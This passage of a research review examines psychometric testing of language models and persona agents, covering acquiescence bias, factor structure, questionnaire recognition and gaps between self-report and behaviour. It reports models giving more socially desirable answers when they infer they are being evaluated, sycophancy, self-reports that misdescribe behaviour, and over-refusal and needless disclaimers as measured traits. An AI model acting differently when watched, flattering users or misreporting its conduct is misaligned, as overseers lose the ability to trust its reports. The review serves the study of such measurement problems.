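A shared bias also distorts alpha. When every item is forward-keyed, a tendency to agree makes all the answers rise and fall together, just as a trait would. When half are reverse-keyed, flipping their answers for scoring makes the bias correlate them negatively with the other half, and the positive and negative correlations between items largely cancel. If bias were the only thing connecting the items of a long scale, reverse-keying a quarter of them would cut the average correlation between items to about a quarter of its original value, and reverse-keying half would cut it to about zero.

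Meyer and colleagues tested this with 29 instruments: the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk. In the models, a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items very strongly predicted a lower average correlation between items (r = −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was 0.85 to 0.96, which is usually considered good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was around zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52. In people, the relationship was much weaker (r = −0.41), and balanced scales remained consistent.

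The pattern held under ten ways of presenting the items, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. It doesn't seem to come from models misreading words like "not", because the forward-reverse correlations on the IPIP-NEO hardly changed when the researchers used only reverse items without negation. The evidence from behavioural tasks is less clear. In one task, a set of choices between gambles, the keying coincides with whether the gambles involve gains or losses, so a model that avoids risk when it can win and accepts risk when it can lose would look biased, although its policy might be consistent.

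Researchers could also obtain a desired profile by choosing which items to include. Meyer and colleagues calculated separate profiles for each model from the forward and reverse items, and the two differed considerably even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The gap was larger for risk than for personality. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training text contains more about personality questionnaires than about risk tasks, so the models may have learned what coherent answers to a personality questionnaire look like.

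The source of the bias is unclear. Some models in the study leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, although training a model to please its users should make it agree too much. The size and direction of the bias were stable within each model, especially across questionnaires of the same kind, so it is not random. It is therefore, in a loose sense, a reliable characteristic of the model, though not the one the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

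### From default models to assigned personas

All 56 models answered without a persona, whereas agents in a simulation usually have one, which limits how far the 81–90% figure applies to agents. If default models differ little in a trait, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and more in bias, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bias accounts for 0.25 / (0.04 + 0.25), or 86% of the variance. If the same models are then given personas that spread the trait more widely, with a standard deviation of 1, the share drops to 0.25 / (1 + 0.25), or 20%, although the bias has not changed.

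Meyer and colleagues include the study by Serapio-García and colleagues among the results that need re-evaluation for keying, but its main questionnaire was the same near-balanced IPIP-NEO. A uniform tendency to agree lowers alpha on such a scale, so it can't explain the study's alphas in the 0.90s. The simulated people's answers were coherent presumably because of the content of the biographies and the model's associations with the people they describe. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* also found human-like consistency under personas, with alphas averaging 0.79 to 0.86 on the 44-item Big Five Inventory across 11 models. When the study varied parameters instead of personas, GPT-4o mini gave almost the same answers every time, and its alpha was about zero.

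High consistency under personas may also come from familiarity with the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested models on the item wording and scoring rules of inventories including the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, and on their ability to steer their answers towards a chosen score. Most were familiar with the inventories. Such a model could recognise which items measure extraversion and answer them as an extravert "should". The study doesn't establish that models do this when they take a test, but if they do, a persona could produce an excellent alpha without making the agent any more outgoing in conversation.

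How much the bias toward agreeing matters depends on which agents are compared. If all the agents are copies of one model and have the same bias, it shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the differences between agents. In a group that mixes models, an unbalanced scale could make one model's agents look more extraverted than another's when they only agree more readily.

A change in b during a simulation would be harder to notice. After thirty rounds of friendly discussion, an agent might agree more with any statement. If b rose from 0 to 0.5, a scale with only forward-keyed items would show a half-point increase in the trait, which the researcher could mistake for personality drift. Meyer and colleagues did not test agents before and after conversations, so the size of this effect is unknown.

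Personas can also violate the assumption that trait and bias are independent. A model told to be agreeable may follow the instruction partly by agreeing with more statements, including those that say the respondent is cold or rude. More agreeable personas would then also have larger biases. The unwanted agreement cancels out on a balanced scale, but on a scale with more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items, it makes the agent look more agreeable than it would otherwise.

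### Whether five traits appear

Balanced items can remove a uniform bias, but they do not show that the remaining differences reflect the five human traits. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tested for this structural validity in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

They first measured the tendency to agree on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. Their index is the average of the forward items minus the average of the flipped reverse items, which is roughly twice b. It averaged close to zero across just over a million people, and was 0.6 for GPT-4 and up to 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's tendency to agree was stronger than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but not statistically significant.

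For the factor analysis, each model answered the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory, 100 times in each of three set-ups. Two used short personas such as "I love to hike", one with the model's earlier answers in the prompt and one without. The third had no persona, and the researchers fixed the model's first answer to one of the five options to create some variation. In human data, the items load on five distinct factors, with forward and reverse items loading in opposite directions. No model reproduced this structure in any set-up, and only GPT-4 even partly separated forward from reverse items.

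Sühr and colleagues treat this as a failure of measurement invariance. A test is invariant if two respondents with the same trait level have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(answers | θ, group) = P(answers | θ)

A language model may start conversations readily in its own setting but reject the questionnaire item "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" because it never goes to parties. It would then score lower than an equally outgoing person. Comparing the two scores makes sense only if the test is invariant between people and models, and comparing two models requires invariance between those models.

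This factor analysis used only a hundred answer sheets, which is few for 60 items. The personas may also never vary the five traits independently, because someone who loves to hike, for example, could have almost any personality. Setting the five trait levels separately in the prompts would make five factors much more likely to appear, but they would come from the researcher's design.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, avoided this ambiguity by comparing models with each other. They gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, which made them practically one trait. They had previously rated five questionnaires on whether their items make sense for a language model. The original items failed and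 versions adapted for models passed, but the five traits did not emerge even with the adapted items. The references to parties and belongings in the original items are therefore probably not the whole problem.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, and found that the training moved scores in the socially desirable direction. If the training affects some models more than others, those models will score as more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic all at once, and the traits will be hard to tell apart. Balanced keying doesn't prevent this, because a model that favours socially desirable answers agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", as an emotionally stable person would. In the equation, this tendency is part of θ, so even the 10–19% of variance that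 Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits may partly reflect how strongly each model favours socially desirable answers.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* looked for common dimensions across a much wider range of tests. Fifty models answered 45 questionnaires about personality, emotion, values, relationships and well-being, and the researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and the second for 12.0%. Thirty-two of the 45 scores had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the first dimension.

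The researchers call it the Pinocchio dimension, because a high position partly reflects a model's willingness to claim human experiences such as dizziness, grief or inner speech. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated several hundred items. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the dimension, and socially desirable items negatively. A model at the low end tends to deny having experiences and to describe itself favourably. A habit of agreeing can't produce this pattern alone, because it would make all items correlate positively.

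The students' six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation between items, so much of the dimension remains unexplained. The 47.1% figure refers to the questionnaires' summary scores, and the share in the individual answers could be quite different. Each summary score gave the most weight to the items on which the models' answers varied together, which favours a response tendency that runs through many questionnaires.

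Models from the same company sometimes had very different positions. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest, at −10.3, while GPT-5.4 was at 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at −7.5 and 5.5. A researcher comparing these pairs on the usual questionnaire scores might report differences in empathy, mindfulness and emotional control, although the models may differ mainly in whether they talk about themselves as if they were human.

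A persona probably reduces this problem. In a second condition, the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe grief or nausea without claiming to feel it. The models then disagreed less about items on imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score based on the items with the largest drops in disagreement had a correlation of 0.86 with position on the Pinocchio dimension. An agent playing a retired teacher can likewise describe human experiences as part of its role. But if the agent goes back to answering as an AI system during a long conversation, its scores could change on dozens of questionnaires at once.

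### Can a language model have a trait?

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, call it an "ontological error" to read a model's test results as evidence of human-like traits. Philosophers would call this a category error, which means applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing. Sühr and colleagues compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse.

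They also argue that a human-looking score is easy to get. Average human scores on the BFI-2 range from 2.89 for negative emotionality (its name for neuroticism) to 3.66 for agreeableness. On a balanced scale, random answers average 3, and so does one answer repeated throughout. Finding no difference between the average model and the average person is therefore very little evidence that models have these traits. A convincing test would look for a result that would be unlikely if the model lacked the trait.

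The heart rate analogy overstates the argument that follows it. A robot arm has no heart, so no data could show that it has a pulse. But Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that language models lack personality, and they ask researchers to check whether the human model of personality explains the models' answers. The dispute is therefore at least partly empirical: a failure of measurement invariance is strong evidence against reading the scores as human traits, and evidence of invariance would support that reading.

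An earlier position paper, *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), breaks the question into six criteria from psychology: traits are internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and they distinguish individuals, influence behaviour and usefully summarise it. After reviewing the evidence on each criterion, the paper concludes that language models fully meet none of them. Several of these conclusions rest on mixed or scarce evidence. On stability over time, for example, some studies report similar scores across repeated tests, while another finds only limited stability. The criteria are also matters of degree, and human traits don't fully meet them either, since people behave differently at work and at home.

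The case against a trait is stronger on consistency across situations. A person's answers may change a little with the setting, but a model can score near the bottom of the extraversion scale after one instruction and near the top after another. Defenders of model traits could compare this to acting, since an actor still has a personality off stage. That comparison suggests looking for a personality in the default model, where Meyer and colleagues found mostly bias and the 244-model study found few differences.

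A common reply is that nobody has to take the word "trait" literally. *AI Psychometrics* uses it as a metaphor, and *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* uses it to mean only patterns of answers. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) treats personality as an observable pattern of behaviour and makes no claim about an inner cause. Even Zierahn and colleagues accept that personality measures can serve as a metaphor for styles of interaction that users value.

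This reply answers the charge of a category error, since a summary of behaviour requires no inner life. But a trait in this weak sense explains nothing by itself, and even a summary can be wrong. When a model's answers to forward items indicate caution and its answers to reverse items indicate recklessness, the score doesn't even summarise the questionnaire. The findings on response bias therefore count against treating a trait as a summary of behaviour as well as against treating it as an inner cause.

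Critics and defenders largely agree that models may have stable characteristics of their own, which human questionnaires were not designed to find. Zierahn and colleagues suggest looking at how strictly a model follows instructions or how far it adapts to its conversation partner. Contreras built a questionnaire of this kind in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Its 300 items concern things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and 25 models answered them 30 times each. The answers yielded five factors that replicated well, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. The doubt about keying applies to these alphas too, and even with items written for language models, the self-reports did not match the models' behaviour well.

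## Questionnaire scores tested against behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They also did four tasks that the researchers had adapted from experiments with people:

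| Task | What the model does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking (Columbia Card Task) | decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them | number of cards |
| Implicit bias | pairs terms for two social groups with good or bad attributes | strength of the preference |
| Honesty | answers factual questions, states its confidence, then states it again on review | match between confidence and accuracy, and between the two confidence ratings |
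| Sycophancy | answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion | whether the answer changes |

The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed. For every trait and task, they checked whether the link between questionnaire score and behaviour had the same direction as in people. More agreeable people, for example, tend to conform more. Chance agreement would be 50%. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the human direction. The share of links that matched was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, the only model clearly above chance.

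This test could easily miss a real disposition, since even a model with a perfectly stable attitude to risk could show no link between its questionnaire scores and its behaviour. The questionnaire and the tasks ran in separate conversations that shared only their settings, and the statistical analysis adjusted for differences between temperatures and between prompts. Within a single model, the remaining variation is mostly random differences between runs, and there is no reason to expect random variation in a questionnaire to correlate with random variation in a card game.

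Questionnaire scores correlate weakly with behaviour in people, too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites research in which self-reports and behavioural measures of the same characteristic correlated at only about 0 to 0.20. According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), people's scores on different risk questionnaires agree with each other, but their results on risk tasks correlate weakly with the questionnaires and from one task to another.

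The persona experiment in *The Personality Illusion* is more informative because it deliberately created large differences. The researchers told models to be agreeable, then tested how well different scores predicted whether a model had received this persona. A one-standard-deviation rise in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by at least 37. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied those odds by at most 1.4, and the effect was significant for only some of the three persona wordings. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed self-reports but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

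But neither persona clearly calls for the behaviour that the researchers measured. An agreeable person can disagree politely about a moral dilemma, and a self-controlled player may calculate the odds and turn over many cards. The results show that these personas had little effect on these two tasks, but they don't show that models' self-descriptions are generally unrelated to their behaviour.

### Letters, housing and advice

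Jung and colleagues tested behaviour closer to everyday use. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. To measure sexism, they had each model write 48 reference letters for "Kelly" or "Joseph" and counted gender-stereotyped words. To measure racism, they compared the prosperity of the neighbourhoods the models recommended to white and Black users who asked where to live in ten American cities. For morality, they had the models give advice on 227 dilemmas.

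Questionnaire scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. For example, the correlation between sexism and racism scores was 0.47, just below the threshold of about 0.48 for significance with 17 models. Correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism they were negative, meaning that models with more biased letters and recommendations tended to have less biased questionnaire scores. Within a model family, larger models often scored lower on the racism questionnaire but recommended more unequal neighbourhoods.

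Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers responses learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire measures how well a model avoids endorsing an openly offensive sentence.

The letter task, however, uses a flawed word list. Its "communal" words, meant to capture warmth and helpfulness, include "him" and "her" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about Kelly counts as more communal than the same letter about Joseph. This affects only one of five word categories, but it may make a model that uses many pronouns look more sexist than it is. The housing task does not have this problem, and its scores also correlated negatively with those on its questionnaire.

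*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) matches questionnaire items to behaviour much more closely. It turns questionnaire statements into statements about giving advice, such as recommending that people who are upset with someone try to see the other side. It then presents scenarios in which a user has to choose between following that advice and doing the opposite. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios.

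Those two figures are on different scales, so a midpoint on one need not correspond to 50% on the other. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that models with higher self-ratings often did not give more impulsive advice. The comparison used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed, so an obviously correct answer is unlikely to have overridden the models' tendencies. However, it tested advice to strangers, such as whether to book a holiday, whereas agents in a simulation have to act themselves. *AgentHabit* (2026) covers everyday agent tasks and asked 14 models to pick the description that best fitted their own typical behaviour. These self-reports also only partly matched what the models did.

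### Which replies a model favours

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models on 104 real requests for help or advice. Each request had five ready-made replies, and the researchers measured behaviour by calculating how probable each reply was under each model. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely these replies matched their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires about their personality and values. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it. The researchers then averaged the models' results for each trait or value.

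They then ranked the traits and values within each model. Rankings from a long and a short version of the same questionnaire correlated at 0.77 for the Big Five and 0.74 for values. Rankings from the long questionnaires and from the replies correlated at only 0.26 for the Big Five and 0.31 for values. Correlations for individual models are erratic with only five traits to rank, and for the Big Five they ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. The drop in the average correlation was still significant, even after the researchers corrected for the length of the replies, which they did because a longer text is almost always less probable.

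The coherence of the questionnaire answers also disappeared in the replies. On the Big Five Inventory, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 9% expected by chance. For the replies, the trait labels explained no more than random labels would. In people, the replies do carry information about traits, since the questionnaire profiles of participants held out from the analysis predicted which replies they identified with.

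Song and colleagues also told models to adopt a demographic persona, such as a person over 80 or a left-wing voter. Scores on the longer values questionnaire shifted much as the corresponding human groups differ, with an average similarity of 0.60, where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity for the replies was −0.03. A researcher who used such agents to stand in for people and checked them only with a questionnaire would greatly overestimate how realistic their replies were. However, the replies were fixed, and the models might have expressed the personas better in their own words.

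### Scenarios checked on people first

A poor match between a model's questionnaire scores and its behaviour in a task means little if the two don't match in people. For *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested their scenarios on 47 or 94 people and revised them over three rounds, keeping 11 that correlated significantly with the relevant part of a Big Five questionnaire (correlations of 0.21 to 0.54). In each scenario, the respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as an amount to pay, and gives a short reason. GPT-5.4 converts both into a trait score, which the researchers adjust to the human distribution of questionnaire scores.

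The gap is the average squared difference between the questionnaire score and the scenario score across the five traits. A difference of one point on every trait gives a gap of 1. These are some of the results, with neuroticism as an example:

| Respondent | Neuroticism, questionnaire | Neuroticism, scenarios | Gap, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.82 | 2.89 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.00 | 2.49 | 0.189 |
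| Qwen3 8B | 2.67 | 2.97 | 0.234 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.03 | 3.56 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.44 | 3.23 | 1.541 |
| GLM-5 | 1.08 | 3.39 | 1.789 |

The smallest model appears more consistent than people, but only because most of its scores on both scales are close to the midpoint of 3, so they can't differ by much, whatever they measure. Among the larger Qwen models, self-reported neuroticism falls steadily with size, while the scenario scores do not. Much of the growing gap between the two therefore comes from more flattering self-reports. This fits Tosato and colleagues' finding that larger models give more socially desirable answers.

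Yang and colleagues also gave the models personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on one trait. In 12 of the 14 models, scenario scores were further from the target than questionnaire scores were. People would probably show the same pattern, because a scenario that correlates with a questionnaire at 0.3 can't precisely predict a person's questionnaire score.

The same data also show that personas can change behaviour considerably. A low-trait persona reduced the average distance between Claude Sonnet 4.6's scenario scores and the low target from 1.36 points to 0.34. High-trait personas made little difference, reducing the corresponding distance only from 0.75 to 0.73. The finding in *The Personality Illusion* that personas barely affect behaviour may therefore depend on its two tasks, its older models, or the direction in which its personas were meant to shift behaviour.

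### Is the model or the questionnaire at fault?

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, which shares several authors with *The Personality Illusion*, returns to the problem. The Big Five might be the wrong instrument, because broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Giving the questionnaire and the behavioural tasks in separate conversations might also have prevented the models from acting on what they had said.

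As an alternative to the Big Five, the study used the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that behaviour follows from an intention. The intention depends on a person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they perceive and the control they think they have. The questionnaire items name the act and the situation, so "I see myself as someone who is cautious" becomes "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

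The experiment crossed three choices: Big Five or planned-behaviour items, one shared conversation or two separate ones, and two ways of making a model's answers vary. The researchers changed either the model's settings (temperature, seed and system prompt) or its persona, using 30 character descriptions. Eleven models did the four tasks from *The Personality Illusion*. Each task had two versions of the planned-behaviour items. For the card game, one version described avoiding losses and the other described seeking gains. Each model had 54 observations per task with varied settings and 60 with personas. The researchers calculated correlations within each model, then averaged them.

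In a shared conversation, planned-behaviour scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the three tasks that the researchers regard as under deliberate control. The best Big Five trait on each of these tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Three of 88 Big Five correlations were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

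Separating the conversations had very different effects on the four tasks. The last column shows how strongly behaviour in the shared conversation correlated with behaviour in the separate one:

| Task | Shared conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
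| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the agreement disappeared. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The visible questionnaire had evidently changed what the models did. The paper calls this priming, meaning that a model that has just rated a policy, such as deferring to others when uncertain, tends to adopt it without being told to.

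Honesty kept most of its correlation, and the paper treats it as the best candidate for a real link between self-report and behaviour. But the behaviour in this task consists largely of confidence ratings, which are also self-reports, so both measures may reflect how a model uses rating scales. The paper calls the result provisional because the two versions of the questionnaire don't describe opposite policies. Its use of theory is also inconsistent, because it treats attitude as the main predictor of honesty but assigns the task to perceived control in an appendix.

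For risk-taking, both correlations were weak and did not differ significantly. For implicit bias, the correlation was strong, stable and negative (−0.66). Models that more firmly stated an intention to categorise people without bias made more stereotyped associations. The paper describes this as expected, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But in humans, stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation of 0.15 to 0.25, so this result is atypical. The self-report does predict behaviour here, but taking it at face value would lead to the wrong conclusion.

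Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the exception in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Personas made self-reports more stable in three quarters of model-task combinations, but they did not produce a clear correlation in any model that lacked one without them.

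The choice of questionnaire therefore explains part of the mismatch between scores and behaviour, since answers to specific items agreed with behaviour where Big Five scores did not. It can't explain the sycophancy result, because the items were the same in both arrangements.

Contreras's *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also found little agreement between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour. 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to everyday prompts on the five traits that the questionnaire measures. The average correlation between these ratings and the models' self-reports was 0.09. Unreliable ratings can't explain this, because they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though even this estimate is uncertain with 25 models. The correlation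 for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Contreras compared different models, whereas the correlations in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* describe variation within one model. That paper also found that models with different self-reports behaved differently, and it recommends using self-reports to help choose a model. The results from Contreras and from Jung and colleagues are evidence against relying on self-reports to choose a model without also testing the behaviour in question.

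### When an agent can still see its answers

An agent's memory can have the same effect as a shared conversation. Suppose a researcher asks eight agents, before a debate, how firmly they intend to keep their own opinion when others disagree. If the answers stay in memory, each agent's stated intention becomes part of the prompt for its later turns, and an agent that said it would stand firm may do so for that reason. The questionnaire would then predict behaviour partly because answering it influenced how the agents behaved.

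The priming effect of a questionnaire can spread through a group, because an agent that refuses to concede changes what its partners read and how they respond. The questionnaire may then alter the outcome of the run. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by keeping their questions out of the agents' history. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* used single-turn tasks, so it doesn't show whether priming fades after a few rounds of conversation or persists because agents keep repeating their stated positions.

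An agent that answers the questionnaire after talking through thirty rounds can rate itself as talkative because the transcript is in its prompt. The rating may be accurate, but it summarises behaviour that has already happened. To test whether scores predict behaviour, the researcher needs to observe the agent in a later or different situation.

Yang and colleagues deliberately used the influence of a visible self-description by prompting the model, before each decision, to state its personality, identify the relevant trait and plan a consistent action. The average gap in 13 models fell from 1.130 to 0.892. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the model of its persona alone achieved about four fifths of the improvement. The measurements were noisy. This experiment used a single run, and DeepSeek-V3.1's gap before the intervention was 1.856, compared with 0.749 in the main results.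 Such prompts may help a researcher who wants consistent characters, but they would spoil a test of whether the questionnaire predicts behaviour, because they instruct the agent to make the two agree.

### Recognising the test

Self-reports and behaviour can also diverge because a questionnaire is easy to recognise. Song and colleagues asked models which trait or value an item measured and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.69 to 0.83 for four established questionnaires and 0.09 for the requests with ready-made replies. For example, "Has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, but it is harder to tell what is being measured by a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend.

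A model that recognises a questionnaire can answer all the items for a trait alike, and answer them favourably. *The Personality Trap* (2026) summarises experiments by Salecha and colleagues in which models' Big Five answers moved towards the socially desirable end once the models could infer that someone was evaluating them. A request for a reference letter or a turn in a negotiation gives fewer hints of evaluation, so the same model may behave in less socially desirable ways there.

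Song and colleagues tested whether obvious wording produces consistent answers by rewriting 84 items to make the traits and values less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five Inventory, the share of variation explained by the trait labels fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, but this drop was not significant. Agreement with the reply-based profiles improved on average. Some of the lost consistency may have another cause, because the new statement about talking is also more extreme than the old one.

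Instruction tuning seems to strengthen models' response to obvious wording. In four pairs of models, the instruction-tuned versions answered the original values items more consistently than the untuned versions, with the share explained by the labels rising from 42% to 61%. With the rewritten items, that share stayed at about 45%. Four pairs are too few for a significant result, but all four showed the same difference.

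Models may also know the questionnaires from their training data (contamination). The 21 models in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* matched items to traits with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. When asked for answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

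These abilities don't require memorisation, because anyone who understands the word "talkative" can connect it with extraversion. The evidence that models remember the wording of items is weaker. When models tried to reconstruct items from the inventory's name and the item number, their versions were on average no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait. GPT-5 did much better and could also supply the missing keyword in 79% of items. Familiarity with exact wording may matter for some models, but most could recognise the purpose of an item they had never seen. Jung and colleagues found that most models answered newly reworded items about as consistently as people did, which also suggests that models respond more to an item's meaning than to remembered wording.

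Han and colleagues argue that contamination doesn't undermine *The Personality Illusion*, because having seen the tests shouldn't make it harder for a model to behave coherently, and the models still behaved incoherently. This is a fair defence of the finding that links between traits and behaviour were missing, but it doesn't explain why the self-reports were so orderly. Knowledge of such questionnaires could explain that, and an agent in a simulation has the same knowledge. After hours of simulated conversation, the agent can easily recognise fifty statements to rate from 1 to 5 as a test, and its answers may reflect what the model has learned about such tests more than anything that happened in the conversation.

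## Assigned personalities followed through conversations

Because models easily recognise questionnaires, some researchers track an assigned personality through a conversation. In an early attempt, *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents one of two profiles, "creative" (high on all five Big Five traits) or "analytical" (low on all five). Each agent filled in the Big Five Inventory before and after writing a personal story of about 800 words. Some agents wrote alone, while others first read a story by an agent with the opposite profile.

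Software sorted the words of each story into 62 categories, such as pronouns and expressions of positive emotion, and a statistical classifier used the counts to predict each author's profile. It correctly classified 98.5% of the agents that wrote alone, but 66.15% of those that had read another agent's story. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so reading the other story removed much of the difference in style between the two profiles. The creative agents changed their language more than the analytical ones.

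On the questionnaire, however, analytical agents scored higher on all five traits after writing, which made them look more like creative agents. This shift occurred even when they wrote alone, and it was smaller when they had read a creative agent's story. Without the agents that wrote alone, the researchers could easily have attributed the change to the partner rather than to writing a story.

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) used longer, two-way conversations in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*. Two agents built on the same model discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, and answered 14 questionnaires after every 12 themes. Without a persona, 23 of the 40 subscales showed no significant change in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7 in the 405B version. The researchers suggest that larger models invent more details about their own lives, which influence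 their later answers, while smaller models more often reply as an AI system with no life to describe.

Personas didn't reliably keep more subscales steady. GPT-4o kept 2 or 6 steady, depending on the type of persona, compared with 5 without one. Llama 405B kept more steady with a persona, 16 or 10 compared with 7. But a subscale counted as steady if its change was not statistically significant, and changes are harder to detect in fewer conversations. The researchers ran 10 conversations for each type of persona and 20 without one, which alone could make personas look more stable.

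### Self-reports and outside ratings

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues compared the self-reports of their ADHD personas with ratings by three observer models that did not see the persona instructions. In the first experiment, agents described a workday in 3,473 separate conversations. Both assessments put the personas in the right order, but the observers gave the high-ADHD persona an average of 20.0, while its self-reports averaged 29.0. The researchers also wrote each persona in three versions that they consider equivalent, and the choice of version accounted for less than 1% of the variance. For the moderate persona, though, the average self-report was 15.1 when the prompt gave the traits as numbers and 21.1 when it described them in words. The overall percentage is still small because the large difference between the low and high personas makes up most of the variance.

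The second experiment had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. The partner was a model with instructions to ask simple questions and offer no opinions. These are the average scores, out of 36:

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 12 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate ADHD | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
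| Low ADHD | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The observers' ratings showed the high and moderate personas fading over the conversation, but the agents' self-reports showed no change. Each observer rating covered everything the agent had said so far, so the personas had probably faded more in the latest turns than these averages suggest. If a rating is the average of the six-turn stretches so far, the high persona's three stretches would score 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4. The decline also varied by model, with the high persona falling by 5.5 points in GPT-5.1 and by 1.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

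The disagreement probably arises because a questionnaire item about a symptom closely matches the persona description, which is still in the prompt, while a question about what happened after lunch can be answered without mentioning or showing any symptom. If so, a steady self-report shows that the model can still retrieve the persona description, but not that the description still shapes how it talks.

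The observers' ratings could also fall without any change in the persona. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms rarely come up, that a bland partner gives an agent little to react to, and that the raters may judge long texts differently from short ones.

### Reminding the agent of its persona

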